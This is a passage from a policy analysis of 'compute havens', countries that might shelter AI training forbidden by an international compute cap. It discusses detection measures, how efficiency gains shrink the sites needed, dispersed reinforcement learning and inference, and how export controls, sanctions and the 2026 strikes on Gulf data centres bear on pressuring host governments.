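| Caps on internet speed | High | Low |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low |

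He recommends the first four. Caps on internet speed would burden everyone else far too much, and monitoring would reveal little because most traffic is encrypted.

A chip registry works well against dispersal because a dispersed run needs more chips in total. Whistleblowers are also useful because running many sites takes many people. The US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people who report violations of chip export controls, and Rahman suggests doing the same for unauthorised training runs. He wants the draft treaty to limit the memory of unregistered clusters as well as their speed, because memory restricts how large a model a cluster can hold. He estimates that this would raise the cost of an illicit 10^25 FLOP model by about half.

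Inspectors who found one site might also find evidence of the others there. But because a training run can continue after losing a site, Rahman advises inspectors to visit all the suspected sites at the same time. Checks by cloud providers would be less reliable because, as Ansari notes, software for recognising AI training becomes less accurate when a customer spreads the work over several providers.

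These ratings assume a developer who has to hide the location of its chips from the authorities, but in a haven the authorities may be on the developer's side. Memory limits and inspections depend on the host's consent, and Rahman rates whistleblowing low against states because a foreign programme cannot easily reach insiders there. The chip registry is the main exception, since it can begin at factories outside the haven. However, a developer with a protective host has little reason to accept the drawbacks of dispersal. Small hidden clusters are a bigger danger in countries that have joined the agreement, or in a host that wants to deny what it is doing.

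### How quickly efficiency shrinks a site

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation, for example through better training methods and better data. Let *a* be the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. Let *h* be the factor by which the computing that chips do per watt rises each year. If a training run needs a site with power P0 today and its duration stays the same, the site needed after *t* years has a power of

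P0 / (*ah*)^*t*

With *a* = 3 and *h* = 1.4, for instance, a run that needs 1 GW now would need about 240 MW in a year, 57 MW in two years and 13 MW in three. The required power falls from P0 to P in ln(P0/P) / ln(*ah*) years, so it falls from 1 GW to 10 MW in ln(100) / ln(*ah*) years.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates of *a* from 3 to 60. Rahman uses 1.5 for a world in which an agreement restricts AI research. The table adds 10 as an intermediate value. It uses 1.4 for *h*, which is close to the yearly gain in computing per dollar that Rahman cites (1.37), though the gain per watt may differ. For a haven cut off from new chips, *h* is 1.

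| Yearly fall in compute needed (*a*) | Years from 1 GW to 10 MW with improving chips (*h* = 1.4) | Years without new chips (*h* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.2 | 11.4 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 60 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Denying the haven better chips would delay the fall to 10 MW by only a year if *a* is 3, and by about a month if it is 60. The delay exceeds five years only if research has also slowed. An embargo can still limit how many chips the haven has, but keeping its chips out of date achieves little while the methods for using them improve quickly.

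The same calculation applies to a fixed stock of chips. At *a* = 3, a cluster of 280,000 H100-equivalents, the size of DayOne Nusajaya's in Malaysia, could do 14 months from now what takes a million today. MIRI has argued that a state with few chips would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage. That is plausible if *a* is around 3, but not if the higher estimates are right.

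Developers made these efficiency gains while their compute for experiments grew every year. A small group in a haven with a fixed stock of chips might find improvements more slowly, but it could use other researchers' methods if researchers elsewhere continued to publish.

A developer could also use a smaller site for longer. Today this is rarely worthwhile, because a rival who starts later with better chips and methods can finish first. Epoch AI considers runs longer than about nine months uneconomic for that reason. Rahman calculates that runs of up to two years would make sense under an agreement that slowed progress. Stretching a three-month run to two years would reduce the power it needs by a factor of eight. Progress at *a* = 3 and *h* = 1.4 would take almost a year and a half to achieve the same reduction. But the longer run would give the coalition two years instead of three months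 to find the site and put pressure on its host.

### Whether the frontier moves as well

Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that leading developers also benefit from gains in computing efficiency. When methods improve, a company with a gigawatt site trains a better model rather than shrinking the site. Kryś and colleagues similarly expect the largest companies to adopt any useful advance in dispersed training and keep their lead.

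PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports a 2025 forecast by Epoch AI that fits this view. If trends continued, the leading AI supercomputer would need 9 GW by June 2030. If *a* is 3 and *h* is 1.4, a site of 5 to 6 MW could by then do what takes 1 GW today. A coalition trying to keep everyone from the leading edge would need to find a site that draws as much power as several large power stations produce, but to keep everyone from matching today's best models it would need to find sites that draw less than many factories.

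The reply works for rules that leave the leaders free to grow, such as a duty to report the largest runs, or for a government that mainly wants to stay ahead, but not for a compute cap that the leaders obey. If the United States and China stopped at 10^25 FLOP, their developers could no longer turn better methods into larger models. A haven with enough chips to exceed the cap could catch up and then overtake them, and every improvement in methods would reduce how many chips it needed.

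A fixed cap would also become less protective. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fit under a cap of 10^25 in about two years at *a* = 3, or about seven months at *a* = 60. To keep the same capability out of reach, governments would have to lower the cap by a factor of *a* every year and then search for smaller clusters. Barnett points out that if this continued until a single consumer chip were enough, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible. Going from a million H100-equivalents to one would take more than twelve years at *a* = 3 but less than three and a half at *a* = 60, though nobody knows whether progress could continue that far.

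Barnett therefore thinks that governments would have to restrict research into more efficient AI to hold back development for more than a few months. He considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, because researchers would still know the better methods, but thinks recovering from advances in dispersed training would be difficult but not impossible. Governments could enforce the restrictions by tracking leading researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work. He acknowledges that researchers could evade this by moving to an uncooperative country. A haven that hosted them could undermine the cap everywhere without running a large cluster, because new methods can spread abroad as easily as finished models.

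The restrictions would also become much less effective if AI systems could do the research. Barnett is particularly worried about such models because a haven could use one to improve its methods with the chips it already had.

### Reinforcement learning and inference

Much of the calculation so far concerns pretraining, the first and most communication-heavy stage, in which a model learns from a large collection of text. Developers now also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the more successful kinds of reasoning more likely.

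This work is much easier to disperse. Each attempt can run on a separate group of chips without exchanging gradients with the others. The sites only have to send their attempts to the training site and occasionally receive an updated model. They can use a version that is two to five updates old, so few chips sit idle while the new one arrives. For a 100-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, each update would take more than four hours to arrive over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, so large models need faster links or less frequent updates.

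INTELLECT-2, the largest decentralised example Epoch AI found, used more than 800 groups of computers to generate attempts for a model with 32 billion parameters. Generating them took four times as much compute as the training itself. If a 100 MW project had the same ratio, only about 20 MW would have to be in one place.

Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though the cause may have been a general problem with reinforcement learning rather than dispersed training. Prime Intellect, which developed INTELLECT-2, then trained INTELLECT-3 in a single cluster.

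As reinforcement learning takes a larger share of training compute, a developer can keep a smaller share of its hardware at the main site. A cap on training also has to specify whether it counts the model's attempts at problems as well as the updates that follow. A cap that left out the attempts would have missed four fifths of the compute in INTELLECT-2.

Inference, the use of a finished model, needs a large site even less than training does. Barnett estimates that a model which took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on just a few. The parameters of the largest openly available models take up around a terabyte, which would fit in the memory of 13 H100s. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets anyone keep 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. Its hardware limits are therefore suited to preventing the training of a dangerous model, but not the use of one that already exists.

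Reasoning models complicate this further because they often give better answers if they run for longer. A haven might take a model that complied with the cap and get more dangerous results by using more compute on each problem. Barnett thinks this may force governments to monitor inference as well as training, but notes that it matters less if reaching a dangerous level takes so much compute that only large clusters can supply it. Running ten thousand copies of a terabyte-sized model, with 16 H100s for each, would take about 160 MW. But the copies wouldn't have to communicate with each other, as the chips in a pretraining run do, so they could be spread across thousands of buildings.

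## What visibility is worth when the host government cooperates

If a host government wants a cluster on its territory, other governments gain much less from seeing it. They know where it is and whom to pressure, but they still need a way to stop it, and the host will oppose them. Such a project can be completely open. The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reports that the leaders of the United Arab Emirates unveiled plans for a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, with President Trump looking on. The campus is legal and has American backing, so it is not a compute haven, but a government that intended to ignore a compute cap could build a similar campus just as openly.

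### What a host can give a developer

Aaron Bartnick, a former White House technology official, told the newspaper that the Gulf states had offered American companies "abundant capital, cheap energy and easy construction". A host government can also protect a developer by making the work legal, turning inspectors away, forbidding local companies to obey foreign orders, and keeping its ownership records closed.

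A host can also keep a site's location secret, though not always for long. The Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's *Major data centre already in works in T&T but location a secret* (2026) reports that the country's government has equipped a data centre without telling the public where it is. But the government's own procurement notices, which the newspaper found, revealed the project. They covered a 20-year lease on the land and the building work. A development bank had lent $120 million for the project. At Epoch AI's estimate of construction costs, that would pay for an AI data centre of only about 3 MW, and nothing suggests that this one is for training AI.

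The location of Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus, was not public either until April 2026, when Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the site. Keeping the location secret had not stopped a hostile government from learning it. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* cites two people who confirmed that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base.

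Owners and users are easier to hide. Hummingbird AI Holdings, one of the companies planning a data centre in Trinidad, is registered in Delaware, and its founder told the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian that he had set it up specifically for this opportunity. In Latin America, many technology companies rent space in buildings owned by specialist landlords. The New Republic criticises this arrangement because it shields the companies from complaints about water and electricity. Renting would also make it harder for a coalition to work out who was using the chips.

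### Why seeing the building is not enough

A coalition that has found a large AI site still has to work out what it is being used for, and a cooperative host can offer an innocent explanation. Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, says Stargate UAE will be able to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the world's most advanced models. Suppose a haven's government made the same claim about its own 1 GW site. The developer could use a tenth of the site, about 100,000 H100-equivalents, to exceed the loosest proposed cap in about four months. The rest could answer citizens' questions, and the site's heat and electricity use need not change.

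The explanation will become more believable if inference continues to grow. The Brookings paper *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) cites an International Energy Agency finding that AI's energy use has shifted decisively from training to inference, and a McKinsey projection that inference will use more energy than training from 2027. However, a 2025 report that Epoch AI co-wrote found the trend unclear.

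A country's population can give the coalition a clue. A gigawatt of AI chips in Trinidad and Tobago, which has 1.5 million people, would be about two H100-equivalents for every three inhabitants, far more than local demand could explain. But the government could say that the site served customers abroad, and that might be true, since users on the other side of the world can get a model's answers quickly.

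The host could settle the matter by giving outsiders access to inside information. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) describes a voluntary plan by G42, the Emirati company leading the Abu Dhabi project, to track its chips cryptographically and verify who uses them. Jacob Helberg, an American under secretary of state, told a congressional committee that this would let American officials confirm that nobody was accessing the clusters improperly. G42 has not yet announced a working system, and the plan is meant to keep American technology from countries such as China, not to measure the size of training runs. The UAE has a strong reason to be transparent because it wants American chips, but a government sheltering forbidden work would have much to hide.

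### Which governments are inviting data centres

The Gulf states have the largest plans and can pay for much of the work themselves. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE should open this year. Reuters reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States in return for advanced American chips. In Saudi Arabia, the state-backed company Humain plans more than 6 GW and is seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to the newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. Both countries want sources of growth besides oil and gas.

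Malaysia's data centre industry has grown fastest. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an early 2025 analysis by the American think tank CSIS, cites a projection that the country's data centres would grow from 100 MW in 2023 to about 3.5 GW in 2027. It also projected that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, would be leasing 628 MW there by then. Malaysia thus sells a Chinese company access to computing power that American rules make hard to obtain in China. This is the closest existing business to a compute haven, although it has been legal.

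Trinidad and Tobago's plans are much less certain. *Trinidad and Tobago signs agreements with US companies* (Associated Press, 2026) describes two memorandums, one with the accountancy firm Ernst & Young for a 300 MW data centre and one with Hummingbird for a 150 MW data centre. The second covers only "preliminary cooperation, due diligence and coordination". The government expects the two projects and the revival of a steel plant to create more than 5,000 jobs, while critics point out that the country is already short of water. It has several undersea internet cables and natural gas, which generates nearly all its electricity.

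Other countries in the region are competing on different terms. GZERO Media reports that Costa Rica, which gets 98% of its electricity from renewable sources, is offering companies a lower carbon footprint. Brazil is debating a programme that would give data centres tax incentives if they used clean energy and reserved 10% of their capacity for the domestic market. Mexico does not require data centres to report how much electricity they use, so a coalition would lack one of its better clues there.

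An opinion article in The New Republic suggests that American companies may move data centres to Latin America to escape opposition at home, where New York and Texas both announced moratoriums in the summer of 2026. That would be a case of work moving to avoid regulation. But much of the investment the article lists predates the moratoriums, such as Google's $850 million project in Uruguay, announced in 2024. Cheap land and electricity may explain that investment just as well.

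None of these governments has offered to shelter work that an international agreement forbids, and several are trying to get closer to the United States. They are evidence that a developer would find many willing hosts for a legal data centre. It is much less clear how many would still be willing if the United States and China both objected.

### Data centres in small financial havens

Some small financial havens have more data centres per head than any large country. *The Uneven Geography of Digital Infrastructure* (Papadakis and Savona, 2024) used an online directory to count data centres and cloud providers in 134 countries and territories. The United States had about a third of the total but only 7 per million people. Britain had 5 per million and Germany had 4. The places with the highest rates included Bermuda, the Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg and Singapore.

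These figures are weak evidence that the same places will become compute havens. Dividing by population exaggerates small numbers. In a territory of 60,000 people, a single data centre equals nearly 17 per million, more than twice the American rate. The directory also did not record size, so a room of bank servers counted as much as a 100 MW campus. Papadakis and Savona note that financial services are the largest digital export of these places, and banks and insurers need somewhere to keep their data.

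They raise the possibility that companies choose such locations for favourable rules on tax, data or the environment, but do not test it. Their data come from February 2024 and do not show when any of the sites opened, so nobody can use them to check whether the rules or the banks attracted the data centres.

Electricity is a better guide to where frontier clusters could go. A gigawatt site would need many times the power that all of Bermuda uses, so Bermuda could register the chips' owner but not host the chips. A few places, such as the UAE, could do both. The UAE has attracted foreign money to Dubai's property market and has the energy for enormous data centres.

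### HavenCo and the limits of a weak host

In 2000, a company called HavenCo tried to run a data haven from servers on Sealand, a wartime fort in the North Sea. Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, had occupied the fort in 1967 and declared it an independent country. HavenCo promised customers that other countries' laws would not reach their data there. It attracted only a handful of customers, mostly gambling sites, and closed in 2008.

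No state recognised Sealand, and in 1987 Britain had extended its territorial waters to include the fort. Fuel and food came by boat, and the servers could reach customers only through networks in other countries. Britain could therefore have cut HavenCo off without sending anyone aboard. Britain never had to, because HavenCo had too few customers and fell out with the Bates family, who took over the business. James Grimmelmann, a law professor who wrote a history of the company, argues that HavenCo failed from too little law rather than too much, because it had no reliable protection against Sealand itself.

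HavenCo was tiny, so its failure is weak evidence about whether a large state could run a compute haven. But a frontier developer would face the same problem with its host on a much larger scale. Brookings notes that a host government may have legal powers to make a company hand over data or change its operations. A developer with billions of dollars of chips in the country could not easily leave if the government raised its fees or demanded the model. It would want a host strong enough to resist foreign pressure and predictable enough to keep its promises, which rules out many of the governments that the fees might tempt.

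### The operator's home country

A foreign government can sometimes bypass the host by giving orders to the company that runs the data centre. International law allows a state to claim authority over its own companies even when they act abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examines how far this authority might reach. It compiles public information on 775 data centre projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion in total, including where each operator has its headquarters.

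| Operator's home | Share of projects | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% |
| China | 8% | 5% |
| The host country (outside China) | 10% | 11% |
| Another country | 12% | Almost none |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% |

American companies ran relatively few projects, but they accounted for 56% of investment in projects with a reported AI use. Richardson and colleagues add the American-run sites to the data centres inside the United States and estimate that the American government could claim authority over roughly 76% of the world's computing capacity.

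That figure is very approximate. It uses investment as a stand-in for computing power, includes projects that companies had only planned, and probably misses many Chinese sites. The unidentified operators matter most, because if all of them were American, the American share of foreign investment would be 84% rather than 48%. The data also end in the third quarter of 2024, before the largest Gulf projects.

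Richardson and colleagues stress the difference between a legal claim and control. Suppose the American government ordered Microsoft to stop a training run in Abu Dhabi, and the Emirati government ordered it to continue. Microsoft would probably obey the United States, where it has far more to lose, and might be able to shut out the user remotely. The Emirati government could then seize the building, but it would have to run the cluster without Microsoft's software, engineers or spare parts, which could be a serious obstacle if the run needed several more months.

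This makes the operator's nationality a good way to keep existing American-run sites from turning into havens. It is much less useful against a cluster built to break the rules, because the developer can choose an operator from the host country. Richardson and colleagues name India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa as places where they found more than $10 billion of projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator.

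### Conditions on chip sales

Chip sales give the United States more influence over the Gulf states than any claim over operators, since both countries want far more chips than they have. The Biden administration's short-lived export caps, which CSIS analysed, would have let the UAE and most other countries each import 49,901 H100-equivalents in total through 2027, and allowed more for companies that met strict security conditions. The caps were meant to keep these countries behind the frontier, which the administration put at 10^26 FLOP. But a single cluster of 49,901 H100-equivalents, running at half its peak speed, could do that much computation in a little over three weeks.

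The Trump administration relies instead on approving particular buyers. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* summarises the terms the administration set for the UAE in July 2026. Exporters still need a licence to send advanced AI chips there, unless the buyer is on an approved list. The list includes Emirati government agencies, eight American companies, and G42 and its cloud division, Core42. The approval for G42 and Core42 lasts 270 days, after which they must either become "U.S. companies" or apply again.

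Nobody seems sure what becoming a US company would involve for G42. Export control experts told EnterpriseAM (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026) that they had never seen such a requirement and did not know whether to take it seriously. G42 might have to register in an American state, sell a majority stake, or put sensitive parts of its business under a separate American board. If the US administration insisted on a sale, the UAE would have to choose between keeping its national AI champion and keeping its supply of chips.

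The UAE has already made a substantial concession under these arrangements by giving up its AI ties with China, but it did so in exchange for more computing power. A coalition enforcing a cap would ask it to accept less computing power, and could offer in return only permission to use chips within the cap.

The UAE also has things the United States wants. It has promised to invest $1.4 trillion there, it hosts American forces, and the July rule praised its cooperation in the war against Iran. Brookings warns that if much of America's AI infrastructure moved abroad, host governments could gain leverage over American decisions. An American president might then hesitate to cut off the UAE's chips over a suspected violation, especially if American companies depended on the same campus.

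### Sanctions

Sanctions could put pressure on a host that no longer needed new chips, because they can affect its banks, trade and officials. Barbados and Palau removed sanctioned tankers from their registers, which suggests that sanctions are most promising against small countries. Sanctions would also make a data centre harder to build and maintain. Richardson and colleagues found that 12% of the projects in their data had suffered a serious setback, such as a delay or cancellation. In Russia, which has faced heavy Western sanctions since 2022, the figure was 36%, the highest for any country, though most projects there had no reported setback. They attribute the Russian setbacks to a mixture of scarce resources and regulation, so sanctions may explain only part of the difference.

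The coalition would have to weigh the damage to itself before acting against the Gulf states. Cutting Emirati banks off from the dollar would hurt the many Western companies that do business through Dubai, and the United States would be punishing a country whose bases it was using. Trinidad and Tobago has much less to bargain with, and the United States could probably end the data centre projects there by asking. The prime minister strongly supports the Trump administration, and her office credits the US government with helping to bring together the parties to the data centre agreements.

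### What the attacks of 1 March did

Brookings opens its paper with the best evidence of what force can do to a data centre. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their strikes on Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the Gulf. Drones hit two sites in the UAE directly, and one that landed nearby damaged the third, in Bahrain. Iranian state media claimed that Iran had attacked the Bahrain site for supporting American military and intelligence operations.

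The damage was worse than first reported. Associated Press' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) described limited, local disruption and progress on repairs, but the strikes had also cut off power, and the water used to fight the fires had ruined more equipment. A further disruption in April took AWS's whole Bahrain region offline. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reported that in September AWS admitted it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of its three UAE zones. The Wall Street Journal found that by mid-September AWS had restored only five services at each of its two damaged locations, while more than 130 remained disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain.

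An attacker can put a site out of use for six months, longer than many forbidden training runs would take, without destroying every chip. Brookings notes that disabling the cooling, transformers or generators can be enough. AI sites are also larger and easier to hit than the cloud facilities that Iran damaged. The fact that they are fixed in place clearly helps a coalition willing to use force.

The attacks did much less damage to the information inside. Most AWS customers had moved elsewhere, some by using backups, before their data became unrecoverable. A developer with a saved copy of a half-trained model abroad could likewise move its training elsewhere if it found enough chips.

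Iran's attacks on the UAE show that a data centre is easy to damage, but not that a peacetime coalition would be willing to attack one. Iran was already at war with the United States, and it aimed most of the more than 2,800 drones and missiles it fired at the UAE at targets other than data centres. A coalition that bombed a site in a country it was not fighting would risk killing the staff and starting a war, and might later learn that the cluster was only serving chatbots. Sabotaging the power supply might be less dangerous, but the host could repair a transformer sooner than a ruined building.

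Force also gives hosts a reason to disperse or bury their facilities. Six people told Reuters that the UAE is revising its plans and will probably spread the campus across the country. Officials are also considering underground sites, drone interceptors and jamming equipment, and might put the most sensitive facilities inside mountains. G42 says work is progressing as planned. If the UAE split 5 GW among twenty sites, each would still draw 250 MW and be easy to find, but an attacker would face twenty targets instead of one. Burying the sites would make the equipment harder to hit and to see.

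### Whether a host will give way

Outsiders can threaten a data centre because it can't be moved. The Wall Street Journal puts the cost of an AI data centre at $50 billion or more per gigawatt, somewhat above Epoch AI's estimate, and investors would lose most of that if the site were bombed or cut off. Doug Madory, an internet analyst, compared data centres to ships in the Strait of Hormuz, saying "if you hit two, you scare the others off". OpenAI was due to be the first tenant of the Abu Dhabi campus but had still not signed a lease in September.

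The same investment gives the host a reason to resist. The UAE continued to build Stargate during the war, even after Iran named it as a potential target. Microsoft is still building a 200 MW data centre in Abu Dhabi, and both Microsoft and Amazon say they will open sites in Saudi Arabia by the end of the year. This suggests that a rich government may accept a great deal of risk to keep a project it considers central to its future. It is not a direct test of how the UAE would respond to a coalition, because Iran was not offering to leave the data centres alone in return for a limit on training.

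How long a host government resists a shutdown depends largely on whose money is at stake. The two data centres proposed in Trinidad would cost about $17 billion at Epoch AI's rate, more than half the country's annual GDP, so foreign investors would have to provide nearly all of it. If a coalition forced the sites to close, those investors would bear most of the loss, while the government would lose jobs, fees and electricity sales. A Gulf government that had paid for the chips itself would lose far more and probably resist longer.

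Timing matters for a similar reason. Before construction, a host can abandon a project with little loss, and a coalition can offer it something in return, such as access to a supervised cluster. Once the site is running, the host would have to write off a working asset to comply. If the coalition threatens to destroy the site and then does so, it also loses that leverage, because the host has nothing left to protect by giving in.

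A small host that depends on the coalition for trade, chips, finance and engineers would probably give in if the coalition stayed united. The Gulf states are harder cases because they have money and something to offer the United States, but they still rely on it for chips and military protection. A great power with its own weapons and industry could refuse inspectors and deter an attack. If it built the cluster at home, the coalition would face a rival rather than a haven. If it put the cluster in a smaller country and promised to defend it, even a weak host could be very hard to pressure into giving in.

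A host country can also change its allegiance before its data centres wear out. Trinidad's earlier government sought bids to build the state data centre on an industrial estate that was a flagship of its cooperation with China. The present government, elected in April 2025, has turned to American companies and the Trump administration. A coalition that allowed a large cluster in a friendly country could find after one election that the chips were under a government that was no longer friendly.
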